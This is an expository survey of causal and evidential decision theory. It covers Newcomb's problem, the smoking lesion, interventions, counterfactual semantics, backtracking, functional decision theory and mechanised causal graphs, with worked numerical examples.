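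The bottom row uses the order that Hitchcock applied to Santa's gifts. That case has the same kind of graph, since which gift you put the sticker on and where the toy is together determine whether the oracle's news is true. But there the order led to the dubious advice to put the sticker on your own gift. The difference is that in Alexandria you care about the effect you have news of, the fate of the library, while with the gifts you care about the location of the toy, which your act cannot influence.

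Such evidence also undermines the argument that the two theories can share one rule. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that the causal Markov condition no longer guarantees that an agent should regard her intervention as independent of everything it doesn't affect. Trying to save the library doesn't affect whether there is an obstacle, but once you know that the library burned, conditioning on an intervention to save it raises the probability of an obstacle from 2/3 to 1. So even if every choice is an intervention, EDT's formula can disagree with a causal theory that holds the obstacle fixed.

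### Separating the decision from the act

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, but came to think that a theorist of rationality should not complain that the predictor rewards irrational people. To argue this, he distinguishes an act from the decision behind it, by which he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention.

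He develops the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours and do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you will get the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems that you cannot sincerely intend to. Spohn replies that your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the act:

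scanner's reading ← decision → drinking

For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. If you decide before midnight to drink, your decision earns you the money, and the next day you drink the toxin without reconsidering. The money is worth more to you than avoiding the illness, so CDT recommends this decision.

His graph for Newcomb's problem is similar:

forecast ← decision → number of boxes taken

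Suppose the predictor reads decisions with 99% accuracy and the agent always carries them out. The expected payoffs of the two decisions then equal EDT's values for the two acts, but here the decision influences the forecast.

Spohn does not think agents should generally treat their acts as evidence. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he advises people who have the desire to go ahead and smoke. He would advise against it only if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking. In that case a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

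Spohn argues that the ordinary graph for Newcomb's problem leaves out the decision, which is a common cause of the forecast and the act. When we remove a common cause from a graph, we normally replace it with an arrow from its earlier effect to its later one, in this case from the forecast to the act. But Spohn also assumes that an agent who is deciding assigns no probabilities to the acts she is deciding between, so her graph can have no arrows into them. Without the new arrow, the graph no longer shows that the act and the forecast have a common cause.

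Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act to the forecast. He means that an unseen decision causes both, not that the act causes the earlier forecast. With this arrow, the ordinary graph also favours one-boxing.

Causalists reply that the agent decides too late to influence the forecast. In the usual story, she first hears of the game when she is standing in front of the boxes, after the predictor has filled them. On their view, the right graph has some earlier cause, such as her character, that influences both the forecast and her decision. Spohn agrees that she should take both boxes if that graph is right.

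He answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this when she deliberates. Most people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question, and he thinks a person can be committed in a similar way. He admits this may be the weak part of his account.

The commitment helps less than he suggests. If the agent discovers that she is committed to one-boxing, the opaque box is probably full, but taking both boxes would still bring her $1,000 more. If she can reconsider, she has a new decision to make, too late to influence the forecast; otherwise, she has nothing left to decide. CDT recommends being committed to one-boxing before the predictor makes the forecast, and a two-boxer can agree with that.

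Spohn has a stronger case in the toxin puzzle, because you hear of the offer while you can still form the intention to drink. But his argument works only if it is rational to refuse to reconsider at noon, when drinking can no longer earn you anything.

*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model instead of using his graphs.

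### Which actions count as interventions

To use any of these proposals, we have to be able to tell whether a given action is an intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that the definition of an intervention does not settle this, because it describes a change to a model and not something that people do. They keep the world and the model apart with four definitions:

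- A *data-generating process* is a set of actions, with a probability distribution over measurable features for each one. One of the actions is the "observational regime", which supplies the ordinary, undisturbed data.
- A *representation* is a set of variables that we calculate from those features, such as whether someone smokes.
- A *causal Bayesian network* is a causal graph together with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents.
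- An *interpretation* specifies which actions in the world count as which interventions in the model.

In the model, an intervention replaces the conditional distribution of one or more variables given their parents and leaves the other variables' conditional distributions unchanged. The definition includes hard and soft interventions but excludes any that leave the joint distribution unchanged.

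The model implies nothing about real actions until we add an interpretation. On one obvious interpretation, which copies the definition, an action is an intervention on smoking if it changes how many people smoke but leaves every other variable's distribution given its parents unchanged.

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that the distribution of A will not change. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A now always equals 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A too, and asks him to try again. When he finally gets the result she predicted, she announces that A causes B.

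The same thing could happen with the smoking data. Suppose a statistician believes that smoking causes cancer and predicts a cancer rate of 20% if everyone smokes. An experimenter gets everyone to smoke, and the rate stays at 11%. Under the interpretation above, the experimenter's action counts as do(smoke) in the statistician's model only if 20% of smokers get cancer. Since only 11% do, the statistician can say that the experimenter must also have interfered with the cancer. Her prediction is then only that 20% of people get cancer if everyone smokes and 20% of smokers get cancer.

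A rival who believes that cancer causes smoking can protect his model in the same way. He counts an action as do(smoke) only if the cancer rate stays at 11%, so his prediction of 11% cannot be wrong either.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular interpretation, no experiment can falsify a model that fits the observational data. They also prove that any interpretation that meets four conditions they consider desirable is circular. They analyse five non-circular interpretations, each of which must therefore violate at least one of the conditions.

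In practice, scientists limit in advance what counts as an intervention, through experimental protocols, background knowledge and the conventions of their field. If the statistician had agreed beforehand that the experimenter's method would count as do(smoke), the 11% rate would have refuted her model.

*Decision making, symmetry and structure* (2025) looks for assumptions that would justify treating an agent's actions as interventions. One is the independence of causal mechanisms, which means roughly that how one variable responds to its causes carries no information about how other variables respond to theirs. This assumption can justify treating the actions as interventions when it is combined with a further assumption and a conditional independence observed in the data.

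The circularity also affects Glymour and Meek's proposal. A two-boxer who thinks that choices are interventions should expect the predictor to do no better than chance. If the predictor gets 99% of players right, she can say that those players were only following their predispositions, not really choosing. But if her only test of a real choice is that the predictor fails, no record could count against her view. To make it testable, she has to say in advance which choices count as interventions, such as those made by tossing a coin or after careful thought. The predictor would probably fail with coin tosses, but if the 99% record comes from people who thought carefully, it is evidence that the predictor can predict choices made that way.

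## Whether interventions and closest worlds give the same counterfactuals, from 1998

An agent who treats her choice as an intervention can replace one equation in a structural causal model to work out what would happen if she did A. Lewis and Stalnaker would have her look at the closest worlds where she does A. If the two methods always gave the same answers, they would differ only in notation. David Galles and Judea Pearl claimed in 1998 that this is nearly true. In models without cycles, they wrote, interventions put no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's framework.

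In *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, Halpern (2011) found that a suitably restricted version of the claim is true of a limited range of sentences, although Galles and Pearl's argument for it is wrong.

### The logic of interventions

Suppose lightning struck a forest, an arsonist dropped a match, and the forest burned. The closest world without the match still has a fire if either the lightning or the match was enough to start one, but not if the wood was so wet that it took both. We can use the equation for the fire to decide which world to treat as closest. In general, we can call a world closest if the equations produce it once we set the variables in the antecedent.

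Galles and Pearl named three principles that interventions obey in models without cycles:

- *Effectiveness*: if you set X to x, then X has the value x.
- *Composition*: if setting X to x would give W the value w, then setting W to w as well would make no further difference.
- *Reversibility*: suppose that once X is set to x, setting W to w would give Y the value y, and setting Y to y would give W the value w. Then setting X to x would by itself give Y the value y.

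Lewis's worlds obey the first two under any closeness ordering, but Halpern gives an ordering that violates reversibility. The example has three variables, all actually 0, and each world is written as a list of their values. The closest world to ours is (1, 0, 0), the next closest is (1, 1, 1), and all the others are further away. If the first variable were 1, the other two would stay at 0. But if the first and second were 1, the third would be too, and if the first and third were 1, so would the second. This cannot happen in a structural model without cycles, because one of the last two variables must come before the other, and setting the later one cannot change the earlier one.

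Halpern therefore considers only closeness orderings that fit some ordering of the variables in this way. He proves that any structural model without cycles can be turned into a set of worlds with such an ordering, in which the same sentences are true, and vice versa. The proof covers counterfactuals whose antecedents give particular values to one or more variables. It does not cover antecedents that contain "or", or counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals.

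The correspondence fails when there are cycles. Halpern arranges three variables in a circle so that each is 1 exactly when the one before it is 1 and the one after it is 0. Setting the first to 1 makes the second 1 and the third 0, and the same pattern holds for the others. Every intervention has exactly one result, but no closeness ordering can reproduce all of them. A closest world in which at least one variable is 1 must have a particular variable equal to 1, say the first. It is then also a closest world in which the first variable is 1, so the second is 1 and the third is 0. But this makes it a closest world in which the second variable is 1, which requires the third to be 1.

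This proof relies on a supposition containing "or", even though the antecedents of the sentences it is about do not. So Galles and Pearl were wrong to dismiss one of Lewis's axioms as irrelevant because it concerned antecedents with "or", which their language could not express. Their mistake matters little for decision theory, since the graphs for Newcomb's problem and the smoking case have no cycles, and Halpern knows of no interesting real situation that has the form of his example.

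For a single act, then, the two formalisms agree, provided that the closeness ordering is one that matches the equations.

### The firing squad

Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, extended the method of interventions to counterfactuals inside counterfactuals. The rule is to intervene to make the outer antecedent true, and then to intervene again, on the resulting model, to make the inner one true. Stern works through the consequences with an example of Pearl's. If a court orders an execution, a captain signals to two executioners, X and Y. Each fires if and only if the captain signals, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Using 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the equations are:

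- captain signals = court orders
- X fires = captain signals
- Y fires = captain signals
- prisoner dies = the larger of "X fires" and "Y fires"

The court has in fact given the order, so all the variables are 1. Now consider this argument:

1. If X had fired, then had the captain not signalled, the prisoner would have died.
2. X fired.
3. Therefore, had the captain not signalled, the prisoner would have died.

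To evaluate the first line, we replace the equation for X with "X fires = 1" and set the captain's signal to 0. Y does not fire, but X still does, so the prisoner dies and the line is true. The second line is also true. For the third, we set the signal to 0 in the original equations. Neither executioner fires and the prisoner lives, so the conclusion is false. The argument has the form "if P, then Q; P; therefore Q", so *modus ponens* is invalid under Briggs's rule.

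The first intervention changes no facts, because X fired anyway, but it removes the equation that made X obey the captain. Lewis and Stalnaker's theory has no counterpart to this step. On their theory, the closest world in which X fired is the actual one, where X obeys the captain, so the first line is false, like the third. To keep both their theory and Briggs's verdicts, one would have to deny *weak centering*, the principle that the actual world is among the worlds closest to itself, and Stern considers that denial absurd.

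The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent always follows her predisposition, the predictor always detects it, and she has just taken both boxes and received $1,000. If she had been predisposed to take one box, she would have taken one box and received $1,000,000. But if we first suppose that she takes both boxes, which she did, and then suppose that she had been predisposed to take one, Briggs's rule implies that she would have received $1,001,000.

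Stern responds by revising a theory that Vann McGee published in 1985. McGee noticed that ordinary speakers also seem to reject modus ponens for some nested conditionals. In the American presidential election of 1980, Ronald Reagan beat Jimmy Carter, and John Anderson, another Republican, came a distant third. It sounds right that if Reagan hadn't won, then if a Republican had won, it would have been Anderson. But in the closest world where Reagan loses, Carter wins and Reagan comes second, so the closest world to that one with a Republican winner is one where Reagan wins. McGee's remedy was to collect all the antecedents and go to the closest world where they are all true. In the firing squad example, this is a world where X fires without a signal, so the first line of the argument is true, and the actual world is still the closest to itself.

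McGee's theory treats "if A, then if B, C" as always equivalent to "if A and B, C". Briggs's rule does not, because the two antecedents may give different values to the same variable. In "had the captain signalled, then had he not signalled, the prisoner would have died", the second intervention overrides the first, and the prisoner lives. Joining the antecedents instead produces a contradiction, so the sentence counts as true by default. Stern therefore adds that a later antecedent removes any earlier one that it contradicts. With this change, the theory gives Briggs's verdicts on nested conditionals and agrees with Lewis and Stalnaker on those that aren't nested. Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, gives another reply to Briggs and counterexamples to theories that rely only on interventions.

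It is hard to say who is right about English because, as Stern admits, people rarely say such sentences. But the reading an agent needs depends on whether she wants to hold X's shot fixed or let it depend on the signal.

### Changing the background instead of the equations

An intervention keeps the background factors and changes an equation. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, do the reverse. They keep every equation and look for different background factors that would have made the antecedent true. Their example has three variables:

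- X = U₁
- Y = X + U₂
- Z = X + Y + U₃

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background factors must be U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

| How Y comes to be 3 | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention: replace Y's equation with Y = 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking: U₂ rises to 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking: U₁ rises to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking: U₁ and U₂ both rise to 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

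Backtracking allows infinitely many answers, unlike the intervention, because any U₁ and U₂ that add up to 3 satisfy the antecedent. To choose among these answers, or average over them, we need what von Kügelgen and colleagues call a *backtracking conditional*. For each set of actual background factors, it gives a probability to every alternative set, normally a higher one to closer sets. We then discard the alternatives that conflict with the antecedent, rescale the probabilities of the rest, and solve the equations. In the example, if changes of the same size in U₁ and U₂ are equally probable, the expected value of Z is 3.5. If a change in U₁ is much less probable than a change of the same size in U₂, the expected value is close to 3, the answer from the intervention.

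*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) gives a simpler case. A stop signal has halted two production lines, A and B, and we want to know whether B would have kept running if A had. If we intervene on A, the signal is still on and B stands idle. If we backtrack, we infer that the signal was off, so B would have been running. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with the agent's predisposition as the signal, and her act and the forecast as the two lines.

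We can therefore apply backtracking to the 99% predictor, using the earlier model in which 1% of people act against their predisposition. Suppose the agent has not yet chosen, knows nothing about the forecast, and uses a backtracking conditional that leaves the overall probabilities of the background factors unchanged. The probability that the box would be full if she took one box is then 0.99, so each act gets the value EDT assigns it, as it did with a backtracking similarity ordering.

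Once she has taken both boxes and found $1,000, what she would have won by taking one box depends on which factor she is more willing to change. She would have won the million if she had taken one box because she had a different predisposition, but nothing if she had acted against the predisposition she has.

CDT cannot use these counterfactuals for a more basic reason. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if two models produce the same values from the same background factors, they have the same backtracking counterfactuals, even if their arrows differ. Suppose a single background factor settles whether someone smokes. In one model, smoking then causes cancer. In another, the factor causes the cancer directly and smoking has no effect. In both models, all smokers and no one else get cancer, so under backtracking a smoker would have been healthy if she had abstained. Only an intervention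 distinguishes the models, because making her abstain would prevent her cancer in the first but not in the second.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not propose to replace interventions with backtracking, which they consider useful for other purposes, such as diagnosis and explanation. They cite experiments by Gerstenberg and others (2013) in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a supposed event. When asked about its effects, which a person needs to know about when deciding how to act, most did not backtrack.

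### Doing without interventions

Two papers from 2025 capture much of what interventions do without treating them as basic. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides each possible state of the world into a list of facts and a list of causal rules. One state is at least as close to ours as another if it shares with ours every fact and every rule that the other state shares with ours. Lewis's "small miracle" becomes a minimal change to the list of rules. Weak centering holds, so modus ponens does too.

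This ordering leaves many states unranked, as one of their examples shows. In a video game, pressing a key makes a character jump, but nobody has pressed it. In one state where someone presses it, the rule holds and the character jumps. In another, the rule no longer holds and the character stands still. The first state keeps more rules and the second keeps more facts, so neither is closer to the actual state than the other. We can conclude only that the character *might* have jumped if someone had pressed the key. To conclude that it *would* have jumped, we have to add to the antecedent that the rule still holds.

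If a two-boxer had taken one box, then either the rule linking her act to her predisposition would have failed, or her predisposition and the forecast would have been different. On this ordering, the opaque box might have been full or might have been empty. If she adds that her predisposition is the same, she can say that the box would have been empty. To work out her winnings, she must also add that the rules of the game still hold. An intervention would keep all of this fixed without her having to list it.

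In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) turn this kind of addition into a general method for defining actual causation. Roughly, A caused B if both happened and there is some true statement C for which B would not have happened if C had still been true but A had not happened. C specifies what to hold fixed, and the definition can use any account of counterfactuals.

In Halpern and Pass's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Suppose that in the closest world where Billy doesn't throw, Suzy doesn't either, because the background conditions that led both to throw are different. The bottle then survives, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of its breaking. If C includes the actual background conditions, Suzy still throws and the bottle breaks anyway, so this reason for counting Billy's throw as a cause no longer applies. By holding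 more or less of the background fixed, Halpern and Pass can bar backtracking entirely, allow it freely, or allow only some of it.

This is more a convenience for CDT than a solution, because to choose C an agent needs the same causal beliefs she would have put in a graph.

### Plans and disjunctive acts

An agent choosing between smoking and abstaining, or between one box and two, supposes one act at a time, so she can use either formalism. She can also use either for a plan with several steps if she treats it as a single supposition, "if I did A today and B tomorrow", because Halpern's proof covers antecedents that set several variables at once.

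Briggs's rule and Lewis's theory can disagree when an agent supposes the steps of a plan one after another in the wrong order. For example, a smoker whose habit will carry over to next year unless she quits now might consider quitting now and smoking next year. If she first supposes that she smokes next year and then that she quits now, the result resembles the firing squad. Under Briggs's rule, she still smokes next year. Under Lewis's theory, she doesn't, because the first supposition changes nothing (she was going to smoke anyway) and quitting now ends the habit. The two agree if she supposes the steps in the order she would carry them out, because smoking next year has no influence on whether she quits now. She should also use a separate variable for each time she might smoke, so that a change of mind doesn't override an earlier step.

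Even then, the proof does not cover some plans. For example, the plan "smoke next year only if work is stressful" gives smoking a new equation instead of a fixed value. This is a soft intervention, and an antecedent that only assigns values to variables cannot express it.

Disjunctive acts cause more disagreement. Lassiter points out in *Complex antecedents in causal counterfactuals* that Pearl's original method does not apply to them, and the proposals for extending it conflict. Suppose the agent knows that the opaque box is empty, and can either play Newcomb's game or walk away with $600. If she plays, she can take only the opaque box and get nothing, or take both boxes and get $1,000. What would she get if she played?

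- For Lewis, it depends on which way of playing is closer to actuality. If that is two-boxing, she would get $1,000.
- For Briggs, a result *would* follow from "A or B" only if it would follow from A, from B, and from both together where that is possible. There is then no particular sum that she would get.
- Halpern and Pass count a result as following if it follows from at least one way of making the antecedent true. It is then true that she would get nothing and also true that she would get $1,000. They concede that this rule seems ad hoc, and chose it to make their definition of causation match an earlier one.
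- Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, take a weighted average of the probabilities under each way of making the antecedent true. With equal weights, her expected winnings are $500.

Playing is therefore better than $600 under the first proposal and worse under the last. She can avoid the question by comparing all three specific acts, and this comparison shows that she should take both boxes.

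That remedy isn't available to someone who doesn't know which specific act is the right one. In an example from Halpern and Pass, Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit combination he doesn't know. If he runs away and the bomb explodes, his running is a cause of the explosion under an earlier definition by Halpern and Pearl, because some combination would have stopped it. But the existence of such a combination gives Bob no reason to stay. To decide, he needs the probability that the combination he entered would be correct, and of the four proposals, only the weighted average can include that probability.

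## Intervening on the decision procedure instead of the act, from 2010

Most of the methods described so far have the agent suppose that she performs an act, and differ over what she should then hold fixed. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *timeless decision theory*, in which she instead supposes that the procedure producing her act has a particular output. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents the later version, FDT, which treats a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs and observations as input and returns an act. The agent asks what would follow if this function had a different output everywhere it is computed, including in a predictor's model of her.

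Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that Newcomb's problem and the smoking case differ in a way that matters for decisions. Suppose someone offers to bind a follower of CDT to one-boxing before the predictor examines her. If she would otherwise take both boxes, this raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should pay up to $979,000 for it. She should pay nothing for a device that stops her smoking, because she would lose the pleasure and her risk of cancer would stay at 11%. A two-boxer can agree with all this, but under FDT she should also act as if she had bound herself.

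### The same surgery on a different variable

FDT keeps Pearl's do-operator but applies it to a different variable:

- CDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E is an expected value, V is the utility of the outcome, and x is what the agent has observed. P is her probability distribution and G is her graph. Inside the do-operator, "FDT(P, G, x)" names a variable in G that represents the output of her own procedure on those inputs. The self-reference is harmless because the graph can contain this variable before she knows its value.

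For Newcomb's problem, the important part of the graph is:

forecast ← output of the decision function → act

The box is full with probability 0.99 if the function's output is one-boxing and 0.01 if it is two-boxing. In the smoking case, an arrow runs from the output to smoking, but none runs from the output to the lesion or to cancer, so the risk of cancer is 11% whatever the output is.

| Act | EDT | CDT | FDT |
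|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 990,000 | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Two-box | 11,000 | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Smoke | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| Abstain | −2 | −11 | −11 |

FDT therefore recommends one-boxing and smoking, a combination that Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could consistently choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own model of the smoking case is more complicated, because the lesion makes people enjoy smoking. People with and without it therefore have different utilities and compute different functions, and the agent does not know which function is hers. When she supposes a new output for the function of someone who enjoys smoking, her act changes only if she has the lesion. If her credence that she has it is 0.5, the advantage of smoking falls from 10 to 5, which is still enough to recommend it.

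They also think philosophers should abandon the example. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would carry no information about the lesion. The 20% figure must come from people who decide in some other way, and the agent must not know this. Sjölander likewise notes that in his model the lesion can influence smoking only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a cleaner case against EDT. An investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost her $150 million. An honest researcher, who predicts her perfectly and knows whether there is a scandal, writes to ask her for $100 million. He sends the letter only if either there is no scandal and she will pay, or there is a scandal and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying.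 Investors who pay lose 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average, and investors who refuse lose $0.6 million. The tickle defence does not help, because she could know her own motives perfectly and still not know whether there is a scandal. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, since neither her act nor her decision function affects the scandal.

### Subjunctive dependence

The two graphs differ because Yudkowsky and Soares think a predictor depends on the agent's decision in a way that a lesion does not. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both display 7336, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and share no history. If both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other in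 this way, because the second would still have been pink if the first had been green.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. When a scribe copies down a calculator's answer, what she writes depends on the answer both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the answer had been different. Subjunctive dependence can also be imperfect. A predictor whose model of the agent sometimes fails is like a calculator that occasionally malfunctions, and the graph for Newcomb's problem includes a separate variable for whether the prediction is accurate.

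Soares and Fallenstein say that Spohn reached the same idea independently when he separated the decision from the act. But Spohn's decision is an event in the agent's mind, which may happen too late to influence the forecast, whereas a function's output does not occur at any particular time. FDT requires only that the agent and the predictor compute the same function, not that her deliberation cause anything in the past.

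### Agents inside the world they model

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory for agents, such as computer programs, that are physical parts of the world they reason about and that other people can copy or inspect. They object that Pearl's version of CDT needs a single variable for the act, whereas a sufficiently detailed model of such an agent would contain transistors, with no obvious boundary around "the act". Treating the act as one simple variable may also leave out relevant side effects, such as the machine overheating if one of its options takes more computation. FDT has a similar difficulty, because someone has to say which collections of transistors compute the agent's function.

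Their main objection is that causal counterfactuals ignore logical constraints. Two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither program's act causes the other's, so CDT uses the same probability p that the other cooperates when it evaluates each act. Cooperation is then worth 2p and defection 2p + 1, so both defect and get 1. But the calculation gives weight to outcomes in which identical programs act differently, which is impossible. If an agent instead supposes that the shared program's output changes, both acts change together, so cooperation is worth 2 and defection 1.

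CDT's recommendations for the same game also change over time. Before the program is copied, CDT recommends that it rewrite itself to cooperate, because the change will influence both copies. After the copying, CDT recommends that neither copy make this change. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this inconsistency as rational.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that the program could not solve the problem by modifying itself, even if it could start early. Suppose a blackmailer has obtained the program's original code and will release a virus if he becomes confident that the program will pay $100 million to avoid a loss of $150 million. The program can now change itself so that it would refuse. According to CDT, the change has no benefit, because the blackmailer bases his prediction on the old code, which nothing the program does now can affect. If he releases the virus anyway,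 being able to pay will save $50 million. The program might therefore pay up to $49 million to avoid the change, although a program that reliably made the change would never face the virus.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point with a story used by Gibbard and Harper. Death will come for you tomorrow and has perfectly predicted where you will be. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and you value survival at $1,000,000. Under CDT, each option looks better the more you expect to take the other. Joyce's procedure for such cases leads you to a credence of 0.5005 that you will stay, where both options have an expected value of $499,500.

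Now someone offers you, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Letting it choose the city gives you an even chance of surviving and an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500. Under CDT, you should not buy the coin, even though you are certain that you will die without it. Under FDT, staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth −1,000, so you should buy it. This result is more troubling for CDT than Newcomb's problem because the advice conflicts with your own beliefs about your chances.

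### Deciding against what one can see

An agent who follows CDT conditions on what she observes and then intervenes on her act. An agent who follows FDT keeps her prior probabilities and intervenes on the variable for her decision function's output when that observation is the input.

In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if she forecasts that the agent will take just that box upon seeing it full. The other box holds $1,000. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent sees that the large box is full. She should take both boxes according to CDT and EDT, but only the large one according to FDT. If her decision function outputs one-boxing when the large box is full, and she would take both boxes if it were empty, her expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. If it outputs two-boxing when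 the large box is full, her expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000, because the predictor would probably have left the large box empty.

The same reasoning can cost an agent a lot of money. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish the agent's secret, costing her $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. He starts it only if he predicts that she will pay, but he wrongly predicts this for 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. It recommends this even to an agent who has received the demand and knows that the blackmailer misjudged her, although she will then lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000. FDT would recommend paying only if his error rate were above 0.1%.

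Yudkowsky and Soares concede that these conclusions are odd. They reply that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, and that followers of FDT get more of what they want on average. They add that a rational agent should never pay to avoid information, whereas an agent who follows EDT would pay for a blindfold in the game with transparent boxes. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is better to be the kind of person who refuses, but deny that this gives someone who is already being blackmailed a reason to refuse. The appeal to average winnings persuades only those who think a decision theory should be judged by how well its followers do.

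Even on that standard, someone can devise a game that penalizes the followers of any given theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem at hand. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they have no exact definition of fairness. For example, a game that punishes anyone who acts as an FDT agent would act seems to depend only on behaviour, but the FDT agent always loses it, while agents who follow other theories may win.

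### Suppositions that may be impossible

A function that outputs one-boxing on a certain input does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. An agent with that function must still consider what would happen if it output two-boxing. Possible worlds don't help, because the function has the same output in all of them. On Stalnaker's theory, "If my function had told me to take both boxes, the opaque one would have been empty" is therefore automatically true, but the sentence is also true if "empty" is replaced with "full".

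Yudkowsky and Soares considered having the agent suppose instead that she uses a different function, which is at least possible. But the predictor has modelled her actual function. For the forecast to match her act, she would have to suppose that the predictor forecasts as though her actual function behaved like the substitute, which brings back the original problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians already reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison works for an agent who has not yet discovered what her function recommends, but less well once she has finished deliberating. By their account, she is then almost certain that the output is one-boxing, yet she must still treat two-boxing as a supposition with definite consequences.

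Their formula avoids the problem by taking a graph of logical dependence as given and applying the do-operator to it. But nobody knows how to find such a graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Pearl and Spirtes and colleagues described ways to test a causal graph against observations and experiments, whereas no experimenter can make a function return a different output on the same input. Suppose the predictor uses a rough model that agrees with the agent's function on most inputs. FDT can't recommend an act until we know whether the model's output would differ if her function had a different output on the current input, and it has no rule for determining this.

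### A variable for the decision rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two changes that FDT makes at once. In a *mechanised causal graph*, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. For Newcomb's problem, the graph contains the chains:

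- decision rule → act → payoff
- decision rule → method of forecasting → forecast → payoff

In EDT, the agent conditions on her act, so she learns about her rule and therefore about the forecast. In CDT, she intervenes on her act, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act and leaves the forecast the same. In FDT, she intervenes on the rule, which changes both the act and the forecast.

A theory is *updateless* if it evaluates decision rules without conditioning on what the agent has observed. Theories that use conditioning, physical causation or logical causation can each be updateless or not, which gives six combinations. In the table, "given x" means that the agent also conditions on her observations.

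| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on D, given x | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | do(D), given x | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | do(D), given x, in a logical graph | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on D̃ | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | do(D̃) | One box | One box | Defect |
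| FDT | do(D̃), in a logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT shows that one-boxing does not require logical causation. When a predictor examines the agent's rule before making a forecast, the rule causes the forecast in the ordinary way, so intervening on the rule changes the forecast. Logical causation is needed only for the identical programs, because physically altering one would leave the other unchanged, while changing what their shared code computes would affect both.

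Updateless CDT is easier to test than FDT, since an experimenter could assign decision rules to people at random. But the rule has to be in place before the predictor examines it, so the causalists' objection to Spohn applies to updateless CDT too.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest using updateless EDT instead of FDT because it needs only conditional probabilities and no graph of logical dependence. They think the two disagree only in problems that many philosophers consider poorly defined. One of these is the smoking case, so anyone who considers it a serious test will not treat the theories as interchangeable.

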